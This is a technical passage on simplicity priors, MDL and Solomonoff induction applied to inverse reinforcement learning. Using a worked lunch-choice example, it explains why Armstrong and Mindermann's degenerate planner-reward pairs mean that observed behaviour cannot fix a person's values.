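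This measure can distinguish models with the same number of parameters. Grünwald describes two formulas that psychologists use to relate physical intensity x to perceived intensity, Stevens' ax^b and Fechner's a ln(x + b). Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated small samples from Fechner's formula with added noise, and Stevens' formula fitted better in 67% of them. Refined MDL therefore gives Stevens' formula a larger penalty.

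A model with one unknown rate of choosing salad needs 22.5 bits to describe Mira's 20 lunches. A model with a separate rate for each situation needs 16.4 bits, including 4.4 for the model's complexity. The temptation account can also produce any pair of rates if its two rewards can be any real numbers. Rewards of 6x + 12y for salad and 4x + 6y for cake give cake a lead of x at the counter and salad a lead of y when ordering ahead. Context-dependent rewards, habit tables and the reversal account can produce every such pair too. All of these models get the same 16.4 bits, because refined MDL depends only on the probabilities that a model can give to data. Refined MDL removes the arbitrary choice of code, but this leaves no basis for choosing between explanations that make the same predictions.

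The *Solomonoff mixture*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, keeps every explanation. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents several equivalent definitions. In the notation used here, the mixture gives the data the probability

M(D) = Σ 2^−L(H) P(D|H),

where the sum runs over all the explanations that a universal computer can represent. To predict the next observation, the observer divides the probability of the data with that observation added by the probability of the data so far.

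Averaging over explanations can give a different result from choosing the shortest one. In the toy code, the named bias is about 2,300 times as probable as the context-dependent preference if the observer compares only the best version of each, but about six times as probable if the observer adds up all the versions of each. Only differences between rewards affect Mira's choices, so 3,906 different lists of context-dependent rewards give salad a lead of 2 when she orders ahead and cake a lead of 1 at the counter. A mixture includes the probability of every such list, which narrows the gap.

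The toy mixture is easy to compute because it is finite. For the full mixture, a computer can approximate M(D) from below, with estimates that never decrease. But a prediction is the ratio of two such numbers, so its estimate can rise or fall as theirs increase. The estimated predictions converge, but the observer can't tell how close they are at any point.

### Is the world simple?

One possible reason to prefer short explanations is that they are more likely to be true. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) discuss Chen's proposal that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Chen accepts that this principle can't ultimately be justified, and treats it as a starting point for reasoning about the physical world. Sterkenburg and colleagues think the related assumption that the world is simple is too strong to accept in such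 a general form. Even if it held for physics, we would need a further assumption to apply it to one office worker's values.

They also consider the idea that data contain simple patterns partly because of how people collect them. This explanation fits Mira's case better, but it supports conclusions about her values less. Her record has two situations and two options because somebody decided to write down only those. A short explanation may work well because the record leaves out so much of her life.

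Grünwald rejects the claim that MDL depends on the world being simple. He argues that choosing simple models when data are scarce is a strategy that can be good even when the truth is very complex. For example, no polynomial exactly matches an exponential relationship, but a low-degree polynomial may still predict better than a high-degree one when there are only a few noisy measurements. As data accumulate, MDL selects higher degrees and gets closer to the true curve.

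### Does simplicity prevent overfitting?

Grünwald's example points to a second justification, that simplicity prevents *overfitting*, or mistaking noise in the data for a pattern. In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2026), Sterkenburg defends a version of this argument without assuming that the truth is simple. It relies on the *capacity* of a set of hypotheses, which is how flexibly the set can fit different possible data. When capacity is low and there are enough data, every hypothesis in the set will probably do about as well on new cases as on the old ones. When the set is too flexible for that, the observer can divide it into smaller sets and accept a worse fit in exchange for lower capacity. The guarantee about new cases can then be much stronger if a good hypothesis lies in one of the simpler sets, and is only slightly weaker otherwise.

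This is a good argument for trading fit against simplicity, but capacity is a property of a set of hypotheses, not the length of an individual explanation. A small set of long, complicated hypotheses has low capacity. The sine curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but their capacity is unlimited, because a set of points of any size can be chosen so that every labelling of it is reproduced by some α.

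One version of the theory penalises individual hypotheses by their description length. Sterkenburg points out that its guarantee holds for any code chosen independently of the data. Hypotheses with short codewords get stronger guarantees, but a different code would favour different hypotheses. A short description in one language therefore does not make a hypothesis inherently better at predicting.

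Modern neural networks make it even harder to justify a preference for simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe experiments in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images with random labels. The networks fitted the labels almost perfectly, which showed that their capacity was very high. Yet networks of the same design predicted well when trained on the real labels. Some researchers explain this by saying that training favours simple functions among those that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that classical theory connects the capacity of a set of functions to good prediction, but they know of no theorem that does the same for the simplicity of individual functions.

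In Mira's case, the overfitting argument is a reason to be cautious about adding a separate rate for every day of the week, but not to prefer temptation to a habit table. With free rewards, the two can produce the same rates and are equally prone to overfitting. Sterkenburg's defence doesn't favour either account, because it is explicitly about predictive accuracy and both predict the same lunches.

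### Is the prior universal?

A third justification applies to the Solomonoff mixture. M(D) is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is 2^−L(H) P(D|H), so M(D) is at least that large. Taking logarithms shows that describing the data with the mixture takes at most L(H) more bits than describing it with H, however long the record grows. This bound holds for every explanation H in the mixture, which is why supporters call the mixture universal.

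In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg argues that simplicity contributes little to the guarantee. The guarantee requires only that every explanation gets some weight. Different weights would change the number of extra bits for each explanation, but that number would still have a fixed limit. Sterkenburg also shows that one can define the same family of mixtures without using description lengths in the usual way.

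A universal predictor, one that eventually learns to predict every computable sequence of 0s and 1s, can't itself be computable, as Hilary Putnam showed in 1963. Given any computable method, someone could run it at each step and write down whichever digit it considered no more than 50% likely. This would produce a computable sequence that the method never learns to predict. Observers can use computable approximations, but these aren't guaranteed to learn every computable sequence, and Sterkenburg notes that any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal computer and limits.

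### Predictions and the parts of an explanation

Even with unlimited computing power, the guarantee would cover only predictions. Let w_T and w_R be the prior weights of temptation and reversal. Both give every possible record of Mira's lunches the same probability, P(D), so together they contribute

w_T P(D) + w_R P(D) = (w_T + w_R) P(D)

to the mixture. The observer could exchange the two weights, or move nearly all of the weight from one account to the other, and every prediction would stay the same. Any guarantee about those predictions would hold as before, even though the division of the weight decides which lunch an assistant should bring her.

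The same limit applies to a practical method that penalises complexity in IRL. Qu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, choose between sets of reward functions, such as sets built from different features of the situation. They assume the expert behaves optimally, so small changes to the expert's policy should not increase the total reward. For each candidate reward function, they use the recorded behaviour to estimate how quickly the total would change if the policy changed slightly, and they treat an estimate near zero as a good fit. They then add a penalty based on how well the whole set could fit random noise, and choose the reward function with the lowest combined score.

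Qu and colleagues prove a limit on the expected error of the chosen reward function, but they measure error by this same test of fit. A reward of zero everywhere would pass the test perfectly, so when the reward is a weighted sum of features, they exclude it by requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. The method could help an observer decide whether more features are worth the added flexibility. For Mira, however, the assumption of optimal behaviour would exclude the temptation account before the comparison began.

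## How many observations a simplicity prior needs

A simplicity prior initially gives the shorter of two explanations a higher probability. If the longer one predicts better, each observation on average raises its relative probability a little, and it eventually becomes the more probable of the two. The number of observations this takes depends on how much longer it is and on how much the two explanations' predictions differ.

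### Bits per observation

Let H be the true explanation and G a rival that is k bits shorter. Before any data, the odds of H against G are 2^−k to 1. An observation x multiplies these odds by P(x|H)/P(x|G). On a logarithmic scale it adds log₂ [P(x|H)/P(x|G)] bits, which can be negative. If H is true, the average addition is

D = Σ P(x|H) log₂ [P(x|H) / P(x|G)],

where the sum runs over the possible observations. This is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the two explanations. It is never negative, and it is zero only when H and G give every observation the same probability. In terms of codes, it is the average number of extra bits the observer spends on each observation by using G's code when H is true.

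After n independent observations, the expected logarithm of the odds is nD − k. If the observer wants odds of 1/δ to 1, setting this equal to log₂(1/δ) gives

n = (k + log₂(1/δ)) / D.

In this formula, raising the confidence from odds of 100:1 to 10,000:1 adds only 6.6 bits to the numerator, but halving D doubles the number of observations needed.

Suppose Mira orders ahead on half of her days. An observer who assumes that she has the same preference in both situations will predict salad 55% of the time, the average of 90% and 20%. Compared with her true policy, this prediction loses 0.422 bits per lunch when she orders ahead and 0.372 at the counter, so D is about 0.397. In the toy code, context-dependent rewards took 13 extra bits to describe. If we set k = 15 to allow for a slightly longer description, reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes (15 + 6.6)/0.397, or about 55 lunches.

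If the canteen serves only soup on 99 days out of 100, both explanations predict soup on those days, so the average D falls to about 0.004 bits and the observer needs about 5,450 lunches. The table adds finer comparisons.

| True explanation and rival | Extra length of the true one | Bits per lunch | Lunches for odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two situations against one preference | 15 | 0.397 | 55 |
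| The same, with a choice on one day in 100 | 15 | 0.00397 | 5,450 |
| Cake at the counter 80% of the time, against 70% | 0 | 0.037 | 179 at the counter |
| Cake at the counter 80% of the time, against 79% | 0 | 0.00044 | 15,100 at the counter |
| Temptation against reversal | Any | 0 | No number is enough |

When two rates are close, D is roughly proportional to the square of the difference between them, so detecting a difference a tenth as large takes nearly a hundred times as many lunches, as the third and fourth rows show.

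### Good and bad luck

The expected log odds reach the target after 55 lunches, but any particular record may take fewer or more. A salad ordered ahead adds 0.71 bits in favour of the two-situation explanation, while a cake ordered ahead subtracts 2.17. The standard deviation for a single lunch is 0.89 bits. After 55 lunches the total averages 21.9 bits with a standard deviation of 6.6, so the chance of having reached odds of 100 to 1 is only about even. Using a normal approximation, a 95% chance requires about 90 lunches. If Mira has a choice on only one day in 100, it requires about 9,350 lunches.

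Luck could also make a needlessly complicated explanation look good. Grünwald and Roos limit the probability of this with what they call the no-hypercompression inequality. If G is true, the probability that another explanation H, chosen in advance, describes the data in at least K fewer bits than G is at most 2^−K, whatever the number of observations. This holds because the ratio P(data|H)/P(data|G) averages at most 1 when G generates the data, so it can't often be large.

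Suppose Mira chooses salad 55% of the time in both situations. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the two-situation explanation would have to gain 21.6 bits by chance, which has a probability of at most one in 3.3 million. Grünwald and Roos add that when G is a single fixed distribution, as it is here, the observer can look at the results, decide to collect more, and multiply the old and new likelihood ratios, and the bound still holds. With ordinary significance tests, it would not be safe to decide to collect more data after looking at the results.

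An observer who searches a whole code has many more chances of being fooled. A rival with a codeword of L bits must fit the data better by L bits to offset its length, plus another K bits, and the probability of this is at most 2^−(L+K). By Kraft's inequality, these probabilities add up to at most 2^−K over every rival in the code. A simplicity prior therefore makes false discoveries rare, but it also delays the acceptance of true ones.

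### What MDL selects as the record grows

With few lunches, MDL selects values that are too coarse. The two-situation explanation takes 15 more bits to state, and its better fit to the data makes up for them only after about 38 lunches on average. Until then, the shortest description is that Mira slightly prefers salad to cake, by 0.20. She doesn't have this mild preference in either situation. An assistant that relied on this description would serve salad every day, which is the right policy if the temptation account is true and the wrong one if she orders salad only for the sake of her colleagues.

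Between 38 and 55 lunches, the two-situation explanation typically moves ahead and then becomes clearly preferred. With more data, MDL can support finer distinctions, such as a separate rate for rainy days. According to Grünwald and Roos, a model with one unknown rate needs about ½ log₂ n extra bits, plus a constant, because the rate isn't known in advance. The ½ log₂ n term is about 3.3 bits at 100 lunches and 5 bits at 1,000. It grows very slowly, while the number of bits saved by using a real pattern grows in proportion to n, so any real pattern that the code can express eventually shortens the total description.

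MDL adds detail more slowly than is best for prediction. Grünwald and Roos describe a general conflict between prediction and *consistency*, which means eventually settling on the smallest model that contains the truth. Methods that predict slightly better than consistent ones keep some chance of choosing an unnecessarily large model. Yang proved in 2005 that no method can be the best at both. Van Erven and colleagues came close with a consistent method that loses very little accuracy. It predicts as if the simple model were right at first and the complex one from some later point, and averages over the possible switching points.

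No method can separate temptation from reversal or self-copying by observing more lunches, because D is zero. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post supporting Armstrong and Mindermann's result, compares such rivals to a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. This ambiguity is harmless in physics but not for an assistant choosing Mira's lunches. The next section proves that such rivals exist for any policy.

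### General bounds on prediction error

So far the calculation has compared two explanations at a time. Several theorems cover a whole code at once.

Blumer and colleagues proved one of the best known in *Occam's razor* (1987). They showed that any efficient method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the observations is also an efficient way to learn. The core of the argument is short. Suppose a rule would get more than a fraction ε of future choices wrong. The chance that it nevertheless fits m independent past choices is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). By Kraft's inequality there are at most 2^L rules with codewords of L bits or fewer, so the chance that any bad rule among them fits is less than 2^L e^(−εm). This is no more than δ once

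m ≥ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A more predictable Mira would always take salad when she orders ahead and cake at the counter. If a 26-bit rule fits 453 of her lunches, the observer can be 99% confident that it will be wrong about fewer than 5% of the rest.

The rule doesn't have to be the shortest one. This is useful because, as the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* points out, finding the shortest rule is often computationally hard. The chapter's version of the theorem even allows the rule to get longer as the sample grows, provided its length grows more slowly than the sample. If the length may grow like the square root of the number of examples, for instance, the required sample can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

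This bound limits how often the observer will mispredict Mira's choices when future lunches come from the same mix of situations as past ones.

The real Mira is inconsistent, so no such rule fits her record perfectly. Solomonoff's bound, which limits the mixture to L(H) extra bits, also covers probabilistic explanations. Sterkenburg shows that it holds on any sequence of observations, whether or not H is true.

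If H is true, averaging this bound over the records that H would generate gives

Σ E[D_t] ≤ L(H),

where D_t is the divergence between H's prediction and the mixture's at observation t. With two options, the squared error in a predicted probability is at most 0.35 times D_t. Suppose Mira's true explanation takes 26 bits, as the context-dependent rewards did in the toy code. Her total squared error over a lifetime of lunches is then at most 9.0 on average. The mixture can therefore be wrong by ten percentage points or more at no more than about 900 lunches on average, however long she lives.

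This is also a bound on behaviour, and it doesn't restrict when those 900 lunches occur. Grünwald and Roos note a similar limitation in MDL, where it is easy to bound the total error of a sequence of predictions but much harder to bound the error of a particular one.

Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, prove a result for an observer who commits to the distribution with the shortest total description. They bound the speed at which it approaches the true distribution p by a quantity they call the index of resolvability. It appears in its corrected form in *Correction to "Minimum Complexity Density Estimation"* (1991):

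min over q of [L(q)/n + D(p‖q)].

Here q ranges over the distributions in the code, and D(p‖q) is the divergence between p and q. A short q has a small first term but may have a large second one. As n grows, length matters less and the best q becomes more accurate. For Mira, the minimum moves from the single preference to the two-situation explanation at n = 15/0.397, or about 38 lunches, as before. The code doesn't need to contain the true distribution, as long as it contains good approximations that aren't too long.

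Barron and Cover's theorem requires slightly more than Kraft's inequality. As Grünwald and Roos state the condition, the prior weights must still have a finite sum after each is raised to some fixed power below 1. An observer can satisfy this by, for example, counting each bit of description as 1.1 bits. The code must also give enough weight to distributions near the true one. Under these conditions, the selected distribution converges to the true distribution of lunches. Since rewards enter the calculation only through the probabilities they produce, the theorem is another bound on behaviour.

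### How many demonstrations IRL needs

Recent work on inverse reinforcement learning gives more specific numbers, and some of it does bound the error in the reward. But it assumes the planner is known, so the numbers don't include any observations needed to learn how the person decides.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a soft-optimal person in a known environment. The reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as taste and healthiness, and the observer estimates the weights from n complete recordings of behaviour. Earlier guarantees for this kind of problem had errors that shrank in proportion to 1/√n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as does the divergence between the person's behaviour and the behaviour that the estimated reward would produce.

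How useful the second result is to an assistant depends on its error measure, which counts errors more heavily in the weights that have a larger effect on behaviour. Suppose, for simplicity, that the only unknown is how much more Mira values cake than salad at the counter. If she chooses cake at a rate of p, an error in this lead counts as p(1 − p) times its square. Mira chooses cake 80% of the time, so the factor is 0.16. After 100 lunches at the counter, the observer's estimate of the lead, which is 1.39, has a standard error of 0.25.

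For someone who chooses cake 99.9% of the time, the factor is only 0.001, and the observer needs about 16,000 lunches to reach the same accuracy. By the weighted measure, the observer already knows this person's reward as well as Mira's after 100 lunches. That measure is reasonable for predicting lunches, because the exact size of such a large lead has almost no effect on what the person chooses. It is less suitable for an assistant that has to decide how much of this person's money to spend on cake.

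Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also assume that every change in the weights has some effect on behaviour, which rules out potential shaping. Without this assumption, they explain, the analysis can still be done, but only for the combinations of weights that affect behaviour. Within these limits, their result bounds both behaviour and reward. They also prove that no method can reduce the weighted error faster than 1/n when the environment is deterministic and the model is right.

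If no reward of the assumed form explains the person's behaviour, the observer still converges quickly, at the same rates, on the weights that come closest to reproducing it. These weights may have little to do with what the person values.

In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues drop the assumption that the reward is a sum of known features. Their observer watches one long stretch of behaviour by a soft-optimal person whose discount factor and level of randomness are known. The method first estimates the person's policy. It then selects the reward compatible with that policy whose square is smallest on average, weighting each state and action by how often it occurs.

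If a limited number of parameters can describe the policy, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of recorded steps. The observer needs more steps if the person moves slowly between situations, because neighbouring steps then provide less new information. If the policy can be any smooth function of a state with d dimensions, the rate is N^(−2s/(2s+d)), up to logarithmic factors, where s measures smoothness. With s = 2, halving the squared error takes four times as much data in four dimensions and 16 times as much in 12. Belomestny and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on N, so no method can achieve a faster rate in general.

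The reward error in these results is the distance to the selected reward, which need not be the person's own. Belomestny and colleagues say explicitly that they choose a representative reward and do not remove the ambiguity. The difference matters in the earlier example, where salad leads Mira to order ahead the next day and cake sends her back to the counter. If we treat her as soft-optimal, their rule selects a reward under which cake at the counter is better than salad by 1.40, almost the same as the 1.39 under reward A. If her true reward is instead the soft-optimal counterpart of B, under which salad is better by 0.61, the method converges on the wrong preference, and observing more lunches only makes the estimate more precise.

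Lazzati and Metelli count the recordings needed to estimate their centroid, the average of the compatible rewards. For a Boltzmann-rational person, their theorem guarantees that every entry is within ε of the true centroid, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of recordings is at least

33 ln²(8|S||A|/δ) / (ε² π_min p_min).

In this formula, π_min is a lower limit on the probability of any action, and p_min is the probability that a recording includes the state it is most likely to miss. If every recording of Mira includes both situations, then p_min = 1. In that case, with π_min = 0.1, an accuracy of 0.5 and 99% confidence, the theorem requires about 86,000 recordings. A normal approximation suggests that about 350 would be enough. Such bounds must hold for every possible person and environment, so they are better guides to how the required number of recordings grows than to its actual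 size.

For a perfectly optimal Mira, the corresponding formula gives only six recordings, after which the observer knows the centroid exactly. The centroid of an optimal person gives 1 to the actions they take and 0 to the others in the same states, so the observer needs to see each choice only once. This is consistent with the earlier finding that perfect choices reveal less about rewards than noisy ones, because for both optimal and noisy people the centroid is the policy in another form, and the theorems bound error in behaviour.

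### What economists can learn from finite choices

Economists have asked similar questions about people who choose without error. Kalai (2003), in *Learnability and rationality of choice*, considers a person who picks one item from each menu, where a menu is any subset of N alternatives. Kalai calls the choices rational if the person has a fixed ranking of the alternatives and always picks the highest-ranked item on the menu.

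Description length gives an estimate of how many menus are needed. N dishes can be ranked in N! ways, so encoding a ranking of 20 dishes takes about 61 bits, and the Occam bound then guarantees 95% accuracy with 99% confidence after about 940 menus. This estimate grows in proportion to N log N, but Kalai proves that a number of menus proportional to N is enough.

The bound applies to predictions of behaviour, namely what the person will choose from new menus. But because the person never makes a mistake, their choices and preferences are nearly the same thing. If the observer correctly predicts the choice between every pair of dishes, the inferred ranking is also correct, and errors can remain only in comparisons that rarely come up.

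Shopping is harder, because a buyer can choose any quantity of each good. In 2006, Beigman and Vohra studied an observer who sees what someone buys at various prices and budgets and tries to predict the next purchase. They found that the usual assumptions about utility, that more is better and that each extra unit adds no more than the last, leave a set of functions with unlimited capacity, so no finite number of purchases can guarantee accurate predictions in general. If utility is a weighted sum of the quantities of d goods, the number needed for an error rate of ε is roughly proportional to d/ε. Both results are about predicting purchases, not identifying values. A simplicity prior would offer a compromise, in which the number of purchases needed depends on the length of the buyer's true utility function. But the observer doesn't know that length in advance, and so can't tell when enough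 data have arrived.

Allowing for more ways of deciding also increases the data needed. In *Falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (2020), Basu and Echenique compare theories of choice when people don't know the probabilities of different outcomes. They measure a theory's capacity by the largest number of choices for which it can accommodate every possible pattern. For expected utility, in which the person uses one set of probabilities, capacity grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the world. For Choquet expected utility, a more flexible theory in which the weights need not add up like probabilities, it grows exponentially. In max–min theory, the person considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set that makes it look worst, and capacity is infinite with three or more states. Capacity determines how much data an observer needs to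 predict choices, so this is again a result about behaviour. It should still worry anyone who hopes to learn a person's planner and values together, because Choquet and max–min theory depart only slightly from expected utility compared with allowing any planner.

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2021) gives conditions under which preferences estimated from a growing number of pairwise choices converge to the person's true preference. The pairs have to cover the range of options closely enough, and the true preference has to be regular enough for nearby comparisons to be informative about each other. The framework also allows for mistakes, as long as the person chooses the better option of each pair more than half the time.

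That condition is modest for an experiment with careful participants, but it settles the question about Mira before the observer has seen any of her lunches. She takes cake at the counter 80% of the time, so under this condition she must prefer cake there. The condition therefore allows the respectability account but rules out the temptation account, which implies that she chooses the worse lunch at the counter four times out of five.

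## Degenerate explanations that no observation rules out

Observing more behaviour can't resolve the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because their observer already knows how the environment works and the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in rare or strange situations.

Two assumptions also simplify the problem: the person takes one fixed action in each state, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The predictable version of Mira fits the first, since she always takes salad when she orders ahead and cake at the counter.

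### Any reward fits any behaviour

The first half of Theorem 1 in their paper is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose someone claims that cake is worth 1 to Mira and salad −1, in both situations. Even though she orders salad in advance, this claim fits her behaviour if her planner orders salad ahead and takes cake at the counter regardless of what she values. With the same planner, the opposite claim fits equally well.

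Less crude planners can also make different preferences fit the same behaviour. A reader commenting on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes someone who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. One observer decides that drinking the coffee is a mistake. Another points out that people who try heroin tend to want more, and decides that not trying it is the mistake. Each observer can pair the inferred preference with a model of human error that reproduces the person's behaviour exactly.

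The second half of the theorem holds the planner fixed. By definition, if a planner can produce the policy π, some reward function makes it do so. A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward can produce any policy of this kind, so an observer who assumes this planner can always find a reward function that fits.

In terms of probability, the likelihood of a reward function is

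P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over planners. Until the observer gives each planner a probability P(p), this quantity has no value. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. A simplicity prior is a natural candidate for that assumption. Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, recalls initially thinking that it might be enough.

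### Five pairs and every possible menu

To show why it isn't, Armstrong and Mindermann build three degenerate pairs out of the policy itself.

The *indifferent* planner, from the proof of Theorem 1, returns π for every reward. It is paired with a reward of zero everywhere, and this pair is the habit account of Mira.

The *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward in the current state. One degenerate explanation pairs it with a reward, R_π, that gives 1 for doing what the policy π prescribes and 0 for anything else. This is a simpler version of the self-copying account than the one with logarithms.

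The last pair consists of the negative of the greedy planner and the reward −R_π. The negative of a planner p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign. The negative of the greedy planner therefore takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Given −R_π, it again produces π, because the two minus signs cancel. By Lemma 6 in the paper, all three pairs are compatible with π.

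The same cancellation works for any compatible pair (p, R), including the intended one, since the sign-flipped pair (−p, −R) gives −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

The table shows these pairs for the predictable Mira. In the temptation row, salad is worth 1 and cake 0.6, with the same hyperbolic discounting as before. At the counter, cake counts for 0.6 and salad for 0.5, but the evening before, cake counts for 0.3 and salad for 0.33.

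| Explanation | Reward ahead (salad / cake) | Reward at the counter (salad / cake) | Planner | What an assistant would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation (intended) | 1 / 0.6 | 1 / 0.6 | Discounts, then takes the higher value | Salad always |
| Habit | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Indifferent | Anything |
| Self-copying | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Greedy | Salad ahead, cake at the counter |
| Negated self-copying | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Cake ahead, salad at the counter |
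| Reversal (sign-flipped) | −1 / −0.6 | −1 / −0.6 | Flips the sign, then decides as in temptation | Cake always |

A fixed menu assigns one of two lunches to each of two situations, so only four are possible, and the last column contains all of them. All five explanations predict the same behaviour from Mira, yet each menu is the best one to give her under at least one explanation.

### Turning any pair into a degenerate one

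Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They ask how many extra bits it takes to convert an arbitrary compatible pair into a degenerate one. The conversion uses six basic operations. The bit counts in this table are invented for illustration, and we assume that they add up.

| Operation | Illustrative cost in bits |
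|---|---|
| Apply a planner to a reward, which gives a policy | 5 |
| Turn a policy into the indifferent planner that returns it | 8 |
| Turn a policy into the reward for following it | 10 |
| Attach the zero reward to a planner | 2 |
| Attach the greedy planner to a reward | 12 |
| Negate both the planner and the reward | 4 |

Each operation is short in an ordinary programming language. The greedy planner, for example, needs little more than a loop that compares each action's reward with the best so far.

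We can build the habit pair from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward (5 bits), turning the resulting policy into an indifferent planner (8 bits), and attaching the zero reward (2 bits), for a total of 15 bits. Self-copying takes 5 + 10 + 12 = 27 bits, and negating it brings the total to 31. The sign-flipped pair needs only the negation, which takes 4 bits.

A language is *c-reasonable* if none of these four conversions adds more than c bits, whichever pair it starts from. With the invented bit counts, c is 31. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable when its c seems intuitively low enough. This excludes languages designed to give one favoured pair a very short name, because converting that pair would add many bits.

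Proposition 7 follows almost immediately. Let m be the length of the shortest pair compatible with the policy. Converting that pair into any of the three degenerate pairs adds at most c bits, so each degenerate pair has length at most m + c. The degenerate pairs are also compatible with the policy, so none is shorter than m. All three are therefore within c bits of the minimum. The argument holds even if the shortest pair describes Mira's values perfectly.

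A compatible pair also can't be more than 5 bits shorter than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward yields the policy. The next table uses a policy of 1,000 bits, so a compatible pair must be at least 995 bits long. The lengths are again invented, and the table includes two possibilities for the intended pair, one of 995 bits and one much longer.

| Pair | Planner | Reward | Total bits | Prior probability relative to habit |
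|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 1,008 | 2 | 1,010 | 1 |
| Self-copying | 12 | 1,010 | 1,022 | 1/4,096 |
| Negated self-copying | 14 | 1,012 | 1,026 | 1/65,536 |
| Intended, if as short as possible | 700 | 295 | 995 | 32,768 |
| Its sign-flipped partner | 702 | 297 | 999 | 2,048 |
| Intended, if much longer | 900 | 400 | 1,300 | About 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| Its sign-flipped partner | 902 | 402 | 1,304 | A sixteenth of the row above |

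In the first two rows, almost all the length moves from the planner to the reward, while the total barely changes. Armstrong describes the general pattern as complexity shifting between the planner and the reward without the pair becoming more complex.

The last column shows that pairs of comparable complexity can differ greatly in probability. Armstrong and Mindermann call two pairs comparable in complexity if their lengths differ by at most c bits. But under a simplicity prior, a difference of 31 bits means odds of about two billion to one. In the table, habit is within 15 bits of the shortest possible pair, as Proposition 7 requires, yet an observer could still consider the intended pair 33,000 times more probable.

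A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft raised a version of this objection about a constant C, which played a similar role there. The reviewer pointed out that C might be large, that the number of pairs counted as "simplest" grew exponentially with C, and that an upper limit on C would make the result more meaningful. The published paper defines the constant more cleanly but gives no number for it.

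Proposition 7 therefore shows that a simplicity prior can give the intended pair only a limited advantage over the degenerate ones. The prior favours the degenerate pairs only if the intended pair is longer than they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is longer but do not prove it.

### The reversed values stay close behind

The sign-flipped pair is a separate problem because it doesn't depend on that conjecture. Proposition 8 states that (p, R) and (−p, −R) always differ in complexity by at most c bits, because negating either pair gives the other and adds at most c bits. Even if the intended pair were the simplest explanation, its reversal would be at most c bits longer.

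For this pair, the constant is the number of bits needed to write two minus signs, which is small in most languages. With the invented figure of 4 bits, an observer who had narrowed the possibilities to temptation and reversal could favour temptation by at most 16 to 1. That would leave at least about a 6% chance that Mira's values are the opposite of what the observer believes, however many lunches the observer had seen.

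Proposition 8 does not establish which explanation is shorter, so the odds of 16 to 1 could favour the wrong one. Engineers often write problems as quantities to minimise, so a language's built-in search might look for the smallest number. In such a language, the planner that people would recognise as Mira's could be the one that needs the extra minus sign. The reversal would then be 4 bits shorter, and the observer would favour it by 16 to 1.

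### Counting computing time

Kolmogorov complexity does not count how long a program takes to run. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested that this might be the flaw. An explanation that turns every human bias into a goal could be short to write but slow to compute, and a prior that penalised slowness would then rule it out.

The self-copying pair looks wasteful. To find the action with the highest reward, the greedy planner computes the reward of every action, and each time the reward function runs Mira's policy to check whether it would take that action. With 1,000 lunches on the menu, the policy runs 1,000 times.

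In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that count running time. If a program for the planner has length l_p, a program for the reward has length l_R, and applying one to the other takes t steps, the two measures are

l_p + l_R + log t and l_p + l_R + t,

each minimised over all the programs that would do the job. The first goes back to Leonid Levin. It charges little for wasted time, since even a menu of 1,000 dishes adds only about 10 bits if the logarithm is to base 2. The second charges for every step and so could penalise self-copying heavily.

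Neither measure affects the habit pair, because its planner ignores the reward and runs the policy once. Every compatible pair also has to compute the policy, so none can score much lower on these measures than the policy itself.

Self-copying can avoid the penalty too, if the planner receives the source code of the reward function, not just its values. The modified planner checks whether this code has the form "1 for following this policy, 0 otherwise". If so, it runs the policy once and returns the answer; otherwise, it compares all the actions as usual. It makes the same choices as the greedy planner for every reward, and its program is only slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude in Proposition 10 that all the degenerate pairs keep their near-minimal complexity under both measures, although they only sketch the proof.

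Armstrong and Mindermann also reply to some simpler proposals. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone doesn't help, because the habit account has the simplest reward possible, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone fails because self-copying has a very simple planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out the three standard degenerate pairs but not mixtures of them. An observer could say that Mira follows a habit at the counter and acts on a self-copying reward when she orders ahead, and could split the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion by changing which situations each explanation covers. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that such a mixture may not be the simplest pair that meets the requirement, but they see no reason to expect a reasonable pair to be simpler.

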